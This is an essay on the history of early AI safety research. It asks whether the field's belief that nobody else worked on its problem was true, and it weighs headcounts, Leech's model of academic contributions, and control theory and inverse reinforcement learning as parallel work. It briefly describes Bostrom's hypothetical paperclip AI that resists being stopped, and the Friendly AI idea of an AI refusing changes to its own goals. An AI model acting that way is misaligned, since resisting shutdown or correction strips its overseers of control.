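# How research communities mistakenly conclude that nobody else is working on their problem: the case of early AI safety

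## What the claim "nobody else is working on this" can mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Many people who took up the subject between about 2000 and 2016 believed that almost nobody else was working on their problem. In those years, control engineers, computer scientists who prove programs correct, machine ethicists and machine learning researchers published work on making automated systems behave as intended. Whether the belief was wrong depends on that work and on what people meant by it, because "nobody else is working on this" can mean at least three different things.

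### The early AI safety community and its problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute first wanted to build a safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers of such a machine, though Burden et al. could not determine when. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after its 2012 conference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival and other large questions about the future. It closed in 2024, and one of its researchers wrote a history of it that he called "an epitaph", *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

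The circle also gained a readership between 2006 and 2009, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It formed around the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and the forum LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Institute from 2011 to 2015, then brought it closer to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the causes where extra money or work does the most good. The people around the two institutes, the forum and the movement made up the early AI safety community.

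Their worry started from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, what design would make such a mind benevolent. The machine could be dangerous without malice. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

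Yudkowsky called the alternative Friendly AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) defined it as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Stability is the unusual requirement, because an AI that improves itself may make a million changes to its own code, none of which can be allowed to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and colleagues drew hope from an analogy with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he would judge it by his current values. For most goals, an AI should likewise refuse changes that would alter them, provided it can predict what each change will do. The difficulty is then giving the AI the right goals to begin with. Human values are too complicated to write down as a list, so they suggested that an AI might have to learn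 them by watching people and asking questions.

The problem had separable parts: learning what people want, guaranteeing what a program is trying to do, and keeping both intact when the program rewrites itself. A researcher could spend a career on one of these without hearing of the others.

### Why the number of other workers mattered

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the research it thought necessary and that it hoped to start programmes elsewhere. A group in that position has a reason to find out who else is working on the problem, because it can use their results or recruit them.

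Effective altruism added a less common reason. Its members compare causes partly by neglectedness, which means how few people or resources are already devoted to a problem, relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* lists neglectedness alongside scale, solvability and personal fit. The standard explanation, given in 80,000 Hours' career guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, is that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so each later person has to work harder to achieve less. In research, the easiest opportunities would be the obvious questions that nobody has yet spent a month on. Rich countries have plenty of doctors, so one more makes little difference to anyone's health. Health in poor countries gets much less attention, which 80,000 Hours gives as one reason why about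 $5,000 can still save a life there.

People who reason like this use "nobody else is working on this" both to describe a field and to claim that the next recruit or donation will achieve more there. How much more depends on how fast returns diminish and on what one counts. 80,000 Hours defined neglectedness by asking "How many people, or dollars, are currently being dedicated to solving the problem?" An essay from within the movement, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, objects that a crowded problem may contain an approach that hardly anyone has tried, which a head count for the whole problem would miss. It is also unclear whether "dedicated" covers an engineer whose results would help solve a problem but who has never thought about that problem.

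### Three claims in the same words

Suppose a man in a small town starts cooking Sunday lunch for old people who live alone. His father died at home and lay there for three days before a neighbour noticed, and he wants others to be found sooner. "Nobody else here is doing this," he tells the people he asks for money. But a church runs a lunch club on Wednesdays, and a charity drives hot meals round on weekdays. He is wrong if he means that nobody else does anything like this, but right if he means that nobody else provides lunch on Sundays. He is also right if he means that nobody else does it for his reasons, since the church wants to give its members company and the charity wants to make sure old people eat.

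A donor who hears him will probably picture a town where old people get no help. The man may never phone the church, which has a kitchen and a list of names. The charity's drivers also knock on every door five days a week. They would notice if somebody did not answer, which serves his purpose even though nobody sent them out for that.

The three claims need different evidence. One group doing related work is enough to refute "nobody works on anything like this". "Nobody works on exactly this" is much easier to defend, because the speaker can always add detail to the description. With enough detail, the claim is true of almost any research project, and a newcomer learns very little from it. "Nobody works on this for our reasons" is about motive, and a theorem holds regardless of why its author wanted it. Motive still affects which cases a researcher covers. For example, an engineer who wants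 to certify aircraft software has no reason to ask what happens if the software rewrites itself.

The community's best-known statement of the belief in print was fairly narrow. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that to the best of his ability to discern "there are no existing major works to cite", as of January of that year. He was referring only to technical literature on global catastrophe caused by AI. Even this narrow claim depends heavily on the word "major". The reading list that Yudkowsky and colleagues attached to their 2010 paper includes two earlier works by Bostrom: a 2002 survey of the ways humanity might go extinct, including through AI, and a 2003 paper on the ethics of creating a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom for comments on the chapter, so he almost certainly knew of these works. Presumably he did not consider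 them major technical works.

The Institute also did not claim in 2010 that nobody was doing anything like its research. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested building on Gary Drescher's work on decision theory and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical programs that make provably optimal improvements to themselves under certain assumptions. Some listeners may still have understood the Institute to be making the broad claim, as the donor does.

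### Two errors and three questions

Parallel work is research on the same or an overlapping problem by others who usually give it another name. People can go wrong about it in two ways. In the first, *not found*, they don't know it exists, as when the man has never heard of the Wednesday club. In the second, *found but discounted*, they know of it but decide that it doesn't count, as when he has heard of the club but thinks a Wednesday lunch is no use to someone who falls on a Saturday. Discounting is an error only if the reason for it is bad. A better search fixes the first error, but correcting the second requires an argument about relevance.

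Even an honest and energetic search can miss existing work. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* retells the story of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who was stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he asked a Soviet mathematician about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

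To tell the cases apart in any given field takes three questions:

1. Did the work exist by about 2013?
2. Did the early AI safety community know of it?
3. Did it address the same problem?

The date matters because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Burden et al. think its publicity may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed. Later work may therefore be a response to the community, so it cannot show what the community had overlooked.

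If the work did not exist, the community was right about that field. If it existed, addressed the same problem and went unread, the community failed to find it. If the community read it and set it aside, whether the community was wrong depends on whether the work addressed the same problem, and often it did so only in part. A community can also overlook work that would not have helped, which is a failure of scholarship but does not make its belief false.

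### How often discoverers have company

There is some reason to expect parallel work in any field. The sociologist Robert Merton studied for years what he called "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists make independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that there were thousands in the history of science; William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Merton's explanation was that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Scientists who believe they work alone are responding to the same pressures as strangers elsewhere, and Merton called "the Robinson Crusoe of science" an illusion. By Merton's account, this theory was itself a multiple, which people had been rediscovering for at least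 a century and a half. In a 1961 passage included in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton even proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones with a single discoverer are what needs explaining.

If Merton was right, "only us" is a poor starting assumption for any research group. But a list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. Clancy collected estimates of the rate, and they are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies perhaps 2.5% over the life of a project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. At 2 to 3% a year, an idea that its author drops has a better than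 even chance of being untouched after 20 years.

Important ideas are more likely to attract several researchers. The proteins with several discoverers drew 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the proteins that looked most promising beforehand attracted far more teams. Clancy suggests that if a rival has a 10% chance each year of making such a discovery, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years drops to 12%.

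In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied breakthroughs using 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing its predecessor. When they grouped the papers by the predecessor they had displaced, some groups were much larger than Merton's statistical model predicted. This is a looser test than Merton's, because two papers that replace the same predecessor may contain different discoveries. Still, the result is also consistent with many scientists working on some problems and almost none on others.

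A multiple discovery can also stay hidden. Merton noted that published findings often go unnoticed until somebody makes them again, so a new group can sincerely believe it is first decades after the result was published. He did not think the second effort was necessarily wasted, because repetition gives an idea more chances of being heard. And on hard, basic problems, nobody knows how many competent people must try before one succeeds, so a funder who cuts their number to avoid duplication may end up with no solution. A newcomer who turns out not to be alone therefore still has some of the value expected from the fruit-picking argument.

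For early AI safety, the important variable is whether other people could see in advance that a problem mattered. In 2005, few scientists thought an intelligence explosion was worth spending a career on, so the low rates are probably the better guide to whether anyone else was asking how a self-rewriting AI could keep its goals. The low rates are probably a worse guide to work on parts of the problem, because aircraft makers and chip designers wanted machines that stay within safe limits and programs that provably do what they should. Their reasons were unrelated to superintelligence, and they had money to fund the research.

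## How many people were counted as working on AI safety

People who said that almost nobody was working on AI safety often gave a number, from six in 2014 to a few thousand in 2025. Others counted grant applications and research papers on the subject, and found about 300 interested teams in 2015 and tens of thousands of papers soon afterwards. The counts differ mostly because some include researchers whose results are relevant to AI safety but who produce them for other reasons.

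### Counting people by their purpose

The lowest figure comes from Bostrom, who told the journalist James Pallister that there were "probably about six people" in the world working on how to control a superintelligent machine. The interview, which the Oxford Martin School republished, is undated. Bostrom probably made the remark in the second half of 2014, because Pallister writes of *Superintelligence* as a finished book, and *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) gives its British release as July 2014. Bostrom did not explain how he decided whom to count. He presumably meant only those doing research on control itself, since Pallister also names four institutes that study threats to human survival, and six people could hardly staff them all.

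Yudkowsky made a similar complaint at about that time. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky saying two and a half years earlier that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival). Peter thought this somewhat plausible.

By 2017, 80,000 Hours had raised the figure to "fewer than 100 people in the world". *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) cites that estimate near the start and argues that such figures were too low. 80,000 Hours described these people as working on how to make AI safe, which would include every engineer who tests the vision system of a self-driving car. There were surely more than 100 such engineers, so 80,000 Hours must have meant something narrower.

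Seb Farquhar stated the narrower rule explicitly in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He counted money because he thought it more objective and easier to assess than people or output, and his total was $9.09 million. In a footnote that Leech quotes, Farquhar explained that this left out "anyone generally working on verification/control, auditing, transparency, etc. for other reasons". He therefore knew that such work existed and what it was about, but excluded it because of why people did it. This is a clear case of *found but discounted*. Readers who saw only the total would not have known about the excluded work. Bostrom had given the same impression in 2016, without a footnote, when he said that any one of the office buildings along a city highway had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety.

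Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours later produced the most carefully described count. His first estimate, which took three or four hours, was about 300 people, and 80,000 Hours published it in 2022 in his *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He spent about two days on a second estimate, described in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), and reached 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. He attributed the increase to better estimation and did not think the field had grown much between the two estimates.

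Hilton counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on the problem counted as one. He left out people still training for such work and engineers who had built AI systems for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. He also left out research on other risks from AI that seemed relevant to existential risk as well, which he called indirect work. He acknowledged that there was a lot of it and that it made the number hard to estimate.

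Hilton's calculation shows how much depends on that last exclusion. He estimated the number of technical researchers in three ways. Going through the organisations in the AI Watch database gave 196, and adapting a list by Stephen McAleese, another member of the movement, gave 267. The third method, adapted from a model by Leech that starts from academic computer science as a whole, gave 580, with an interval of 125 to 1,848. Starting from the universities therefore produced an estimate two to three times the others, even under Hilton's own strict definition. He combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high values and gave about 310, where an ordinary average would have given about 350.

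A commenter on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* wrote that counting only people who work on existential risk came close to counting "a strict subset of EAs", so asking why so few people worked on AI safety after ten years was much like asking why there were so few effective altruists. A count made this way could not show whether people outside effective altruism were working on the problem.

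McAleese's estimate of the number of people working on AI safety rose from 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), he searched for organisations that worked on AI safety and estimated from their websites how many people at each did so. He counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that this measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and that many others did the work without using the label. McAleese agreed, and said his method would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who spends part of each week on benchmarks and part on new alignment methods. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that McAleese had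 overcounted there, crediting the centre with 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing very advanced AI.

In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours judged the undercount to be the larger error and guessed that "a few thousand people" were working on major risks from AI. McAleese had himself suspected, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new effective altruist organisations. Small estimates still appeared. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred, based on a rough estimate of how the AI companies staff their safety teams.

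### Counting by subject

The earliest evidence from outside the community's own lists is a call for grant applications. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute invited researchers to compete for $6 million of that money.

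The Future of Life Institute did not know how many teams would apply, given the short notice and what it considered an unusual topic. By 30 March, about 300 teams had asked for a total of about $100 million, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). The institute invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million for research in computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields. Three of the projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were about AI systems that learn what people prefer by watching them, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had contributed $1.2 million. Another grant went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI.

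All this happened within about a year of Bostrom's "about six people". The applicants asked for roughly eleven times the total that Farquhar reported two years later, although they presumably meant to spend it over several years. An application is weaker evidence than a paper, because it shows only that a team wants to do the work and thinks it can, and academics are practised at redescribing their existing plans when new money appears. But few teams could write a serious proposal in two months on a subject they knew nothing about. The call therefore suggests that in early 2015 hundreds of groups had some relevant skill, and that most of them were missing from every headcount of the time. The number of applications doesn't show whether these groups were already doing the work.

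The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that all investment so far had gone into making AI systems more intelligent, and that the grants were "the first time there's been an investment in the other", meaning the wisdom to manage those systems (Malay Mail, 2015). This was wrong even on a narrow reading. Pallister had already reported that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had put millions into research on controlling AI.

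Later counts used published papers. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for groups of related papers on three subjects: robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability (working out why a system produces the outputs it does) and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people). It found eight such groups, containing a little over 15,000 papers according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The same search method found more than 1.9 million papers on AI as a whole, so the three subjects made up about 0.8% of the total.

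The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, counted more broadly. Its *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The tables in ETO's *AI safety*, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with an American author. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

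ETO counts research as AI safety if it aims directly at making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, this includes research on hostile inputs, distribution shift (a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use), explaining a system's outputs, unwanted bias, monitoring, testing and alignment with human values. An author's reasons for writing do not matter. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then trained a program to apply their definition to the rest. The program makes mistakes, and ETO asks readers to treat the totals as estimates. ETO also acknowledges that someone worried mainly about the long-term dangers of AI may have a different body of research in mind.

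Even by this generous rule, safety made up only about 2% of AI research, which ETO called "a drop in the bucket." People who said that AI safety was small compared with the rest of AI were right whichever way they counted.

### What each kind of count misses

Nobody can tell how many researchers wrote the 45,000 papers without much more information than ETO's totals provide, because one person may write ten papers in six years and a single paper may have eight authors.

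The lists of institutions are easier to compare. The three with the most safety articles in ETO's tables are Carnegie Mellon University (646), Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). McAleese's list of organisations includes none of them. The commenter who objected to that list suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at Carnegie Mellon's work on "Responsible AI", a label that a search for "AI safety" might well miss. McAleese also does not list the German engineering company Robert Bosch, which has 93 articles in ETO's tables.

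The Stanford Center for AI Safety shows how arbitrary the choice of whom to count can be. In 2020 Leech cited it as an example of work that the movement's headcounts left out, because its researchers were studying many of the same topics with "zero mention" of alignment or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In 2025 McAleese included it, with a founding date of 2018 and 20 full-time equivalents, a fifth of the 2017 figure of "fewer than 100". Some of the growth between headcounts comes from people like these, who had been working for years before the movement counted them.

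ETO's count also misses some safety work. Its rules exclude research agendas, and a paper is less likely to count if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for later work. Much of the early writing on Friendly AI was of that kind. ETO also draws on academic articles, whereas about half of the safety researchers in a 2022 survey cited in *Unintentional AI safety research* considered the Alignment Forum, a website, their main place to publish. A count by subject can therefore include a paper on gender bias in hiring software and miss an essay on whether a self-improving machine would keep its goals.

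People who agreed on the purpose rule could still reach very different counts. In 2020, Leech tried to estimate the size of what he called "EA safety", meaning independent researchers and the safety teams at places like MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and DeepMind. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew 37 of them to be full-time. An annual review by a writer called Larks covered about 110 researchers. The AI Watch database listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

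The counts provide little evidence about the years before 2014, when the community formed its belief. McAleese plotted organisations and staff for every year from 2010, but he compiled the figures in 2025 and counted only organisations he had found by searching for work on AI safety. ETO's series starts in 2017, and some of the papers in it may exist because *Superintelligence* and the 2015 grants had made the subject respectable. The counts by subject do show that the purpose rule can leave out a large body of work.

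### Leech's model

Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to set a lower bound on how much academics contribute to AI safety without meaning to, compared with what the dedicated groups contribute. He defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling AGI.

Leech began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then asked what share of their work was relevant:

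SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- **SR** is the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety.
- **C** is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, which means making systems able to do more.
- **S** is the share that goes into short-term safety, which means making present systems reliable.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
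- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

The first bracket covers people who were trying to make AI more capable and made it safer in the process. Leech's example is robustness, because a system that noise can easily break is both unsafe and not much use. The second bracket covers people who set out to make today's systems safe. SL applies to both groups because making a present-day system more reliable may not teach anyone how to control a far more powerful one.

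Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the number whose work is relevant. Leech then discounted each of them by 80%, so five relevant academics count as one person working directly on AGI safety. He called this discount very high and chose it for the sake of argument. People in the movement complained that academics chased publications, conformed too much and lost time to paperwork, and he thought they had a point. He did not count academia's advantages, such as senior people who can train juniors, influence over policy and access to government money. He also left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and university centres that already belonged to the movement.

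Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, that C is 90% and S is 5%, and that the remaining 5% of the work is neither. Let CS be 5% and SL 10%. Then

SR = (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0045 + 0.0050 = 0.0095

Slightly under 1% of academic AI research is relevant to long-term safety, which is the work of 855 people. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 171 dedicated researchers. Larks's review included about 110, so academics contribute more in total even under these assumptions. Nearly half of their contribution comes from people working on capabilities.

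SL multiplies both terms, so it can be factored out: SR = SL × (C × CS + S). Halving SL therefore halves SR. Halving S or CS reduces SR by less, because each affects only one of the two terms. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Academics' discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 171 |
| Number of academics | 90,000 | 103,000 | 196 |
| CS | 5% | 10% | 252 |
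| S | 5% | 10% | 261 |
| SL | 10% | 1% | 17 |
| SL | 10% | 50% | 855 |
| Discount | 80% | 98% | 17 |
| Discount | 80% | 10% | 770 |

SL and the discount affect the result most, partly because the result is proportional to SL and to the value left after the discount, and partly because people disagree about them so much. Nobody in the debate thought the number of AI academics was wrong by a factor of 50. But as Leech himself pointed out, a researcher who believes that short-term and long-term safety are different problems will choose an SL near zero, which makes the estimated academic contribution close to zero however many academics there are.

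The answer depends only on SL multiplied by the value left after the discount. If 10% of short-term work is relevant and each piece is worth a fifth as much as direct work, the total is the same as if 2% were relevant and worth full value. This makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who suspects that academics rarely help because that isn't their aim might lower SL and then raise the discount for the same reason. Leech wrote that he was relying on the overlap figures to account for the effect of actually trying to solve the problem, but he was unsure that they did.

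### The dispute over the discount

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied beneath Leech's post that an 80% discount was probably too small. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. He proposed setting the discount by judging how much of the valuable work each side had done. He judged that the dedicated groups had done something like 70% of the work, weighted by value.

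With the illustrative numbers above, Shlegeris's 70% implies discounting each academic's work by about 95%. If 110 dedicated researchers produced 70% of the value, the other 30% equals the output of about 47 more. Spread over 855 academics, that is about 5.5% of a dedicated researcher each. This discount is much steeper than Leech's, as Shlegeris said it would be. But his figure attributes 30% of the value to people the usual headcounts omitted, so someone who accepts it could still find "nobody else is working on this" badly misleading.

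Leech agreed that weighting by value was better than counting people, which he had done because it was easier. He asked whether anyone had reviewed contributions to alignment in a way that would provide the weights. Apparently nobody had, so the 70% figure is one well-informed person's impression.

Shlegeris also used Leech's examples against him. As a sanity check on his model, Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including Gödel machines and inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. But he had also remarked that two pieces of work from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Shlegeris thought this was hard to square with the claim that academia and the dedicated groups were about equally productive. Leech answered that he had only happened across these nine, and that if even he could name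 nine, there were probably many more. The list is weak evidence for either position. The Institute already knew about at least one item on it, since Yudkowsky and colleagues had recommended in 2010 that researchers build on Gödel machines.

Other commenters questioned whether a single discount made sense. One, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when its author has never heard that AI might threaten humanity's survival. He could imagine a loss of 10% but would not have been very surprised by 98%. In the table above, those two values give 770 and 17. He added that if the loss is large, it makes sense to explain the danger to academics, because their work would then become much more useful.

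Another commenter distinguished work that improves a field in general from work on one problem within it. Better tools and theories help with every nearby problem, but as a field grows it branches, and a smaller share of new work is relevant to any problem outside its main interests. On this account, past AI research had helped alignment significantly, but each further year of it would help less unless alignment became one of the field's main interests. If so, the discount on general AI research should have been lowest in the community's early years, when its members had the most reason to read what others had written.

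Commenters also raised objections largely unrelated to the size of the discount. One argued that most mainstream research speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, so its net effect may be zero or negative. Another pointed out that a large total can hide a gap. If a safe system needs both robustness and alignment, a thousand people working on robustness cannot make up for having nobody working on alignment. Leech replied that he had never meant to suggest direct work was unnecessary. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that a similar undercount affects most causes.

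A later commenter thought Leech had been too cautious because he had left out industry. The commenter was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, where distribution shift was a constant problem. The team had to build further models to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation before passing it to the diagnostic model. The commenter argued that every company that deployed machine learning had similar problems and strong commercial reasons to solve them. Leech accepted that his model gave industry too little weight. He had estimated companies' published research at about a tenth of academia's, and he had no figure for their unpublished work.

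Looking back on the exchange, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". This seems fair. The model cannot establish how much academics contributed, but it does show that nobody could dismiss them just because most of their work was irrelevant, since the field was so large that even a very small relevant share was enough to matter.

A better estimate would have to treat each field separately. The radiology commenter thought plenty of capable people were already working on robustness, but also that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems' outputs was nearly useless for understanding how the systems worked. Even this one commenter would need at least two discounts. Andrew Critch's survey with David Krueger had supplied Leech's list of relevant areas, and Critch followed it with a ranking of existing research fields that also considered how neglected each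 one was. A field-by-field estimate can rest on what people in each field had already proved or built, which a reader can look up, instead of a guess about the average academic.

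## Control theory: inferring goals and keeping machines within safe limits

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who had doubts about MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Part of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is about how an AI might come to have the right goals. Steinhardt agreed that the "meta-utility function", a rule by which an AI works out what to value as it learns more, was a real problem. But he thought people had plenty of reason to solve it before AI overtook humans. "Great! Who's working on it?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years.

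Steinhardt then thought of some people in reinforcement learning who were. In that field, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In their work, an expert drove a car or played a video game, and the program tried to infer which goals explained the expert's actions. Yudkowsky replied, "I have not heard of that as a reinforcement learning paradigm", and asked whether it was less general in practice than it sounded.

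In Steinhardt's example, a vehicle had to learn that smooth road is good, that bumpy or slippery road is worse, and that leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky asked whether somebody had sorted the ground into these types beforehand. He said he would be very impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. Steinhardt answered that the types were "pre-classified" and that he didn't think the work was "anywhere close to solving the general problem". He only wanted to show that people were working on the problem, and he wasn't convinced that the work was much cruder than the methods AI programs then used to form beliefs.

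Within a few sentences, the work had gone from not found to found but discounted. The objection was serious, since a program that chooses weights for somebody else's list of road types has not learned what a road type is. Yudkowsky wanted something closer to a program with no prior knowledge of video games that watched a person play Super Mario Bros. and inferred from the jumping and dodging that the player wanted to survive.

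The remark was off the cuff and is evidence about only one man. Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by watching people, so he had the idea but apparently didn't know that a research field was devoted to it. Machine learning researchers had been publishing on the problem for more than a decade, and control engineers had started in 1964.

### Working out what a pilot wants

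Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with steering a machine by measuring what it does and correcting it. In optimal control, the engineer writes down a performance index, a formula that scores the machine's behaviour. The engineer then derives the control law, the rule for what to do in each situation, that gets the best score. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem of finding the performance indices for which a given control law is the best one.

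Kalman hoped to find properties that all optimal control laws share. A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the idea to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They began with a complaint that would have been familiar at MIRI, that engineers could compute the best control law for a given performance index but did not know which index to use. Some tried one set of weights after another until the machine's behaviour looked good. They wrote that the engineer has an obligation to define "best" but "can only imperfectly fulfill" it. They proposed to start from a human operator's behaviour and calculate what that person was optimising.

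Their simplest case has one variable. Let *x* be the error, such as an aircraft's distance from its course, and let *u* be the operator's correction. Without any correction the error shrinks at a rate *a*:

dx/dt = −ax + u

The operator corrects in proportion to the error, so u = −Kx, where a larger *K* means a firmer hand. Now suppose the operator is minimising the total, over time, of Qx² + Ru². *Q* is the weight on error and *R* the weight on effort. Obermayer and Muckler set *R* to 1 and derived

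Q = K(K + 2a)

If *a* is 1 and an observer measures *K* as 2, then Q = 2 × (2 + 2) = 8. The operator behaves as though a squared unit of error were eight times as bad as a squared unit of effort. For an operator who corrects more gently, with *K* at 1, Q is 3, so that operator seems to mind errors less.

The answer is not unique, because *R* = 1 was only a convention. An operator with *Q* = 16 and *R* = 2, or with *Q* = 800 and *R* = 100, would move the controls in exactly the same way, so only the ratio of the two weights can be inferred from behaviour. Adding variables leaves more weights undetermined. Three variables have six possible weights, three on the squares and three on the products of pairs, and the method can solve for only three of them. Obermayer and Muckler dealt with this by assuming that the weights on the products were zero.

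They then ran the calculation on published mathematical descriptions of people performing tracking tasks, with little data, usually from one person per condition. Every weight came out positive in the simplest task, but some were negative in several harder ones, which taken literally means that the operator wanted a larger error. Obermayer and Muckler looked for other explanations. The operators might have been responding to information that the descriptions left out, or minimising something other than squared error. A person who minimises the absolute size of the error, for example, can look irrational if the method assumes squared error. The method also left out the operator's reaction time, on the assumption that people do not delay deliberately.

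Without such restrictions, the claim that a person is optimising something rules out very little. Obermayer and Muckler noted that even an unstable system is "optimal" under a suitable index. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) later proved that every linear system whose controller responds only to the current state is optimal for some quadratic index, if the index can include products of state and control.

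### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for learning programs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their setting was a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states *S* that the world can be in;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition function T(s′|s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
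- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less;
- a reward function R(s), which says how good it is to be in each state.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function *R* as given and searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where γ discounts later rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy or a record of someone's behaviour, along with the rest of the decision problem except *R*, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal.

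The condition that such a function must satisfy is short. Write V(s) for the total reward that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it keeps behaving as observed. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives that the observed action *a\** is optimal exactly when, for every state *s* and every other action *a*,

Σ T(s′|s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

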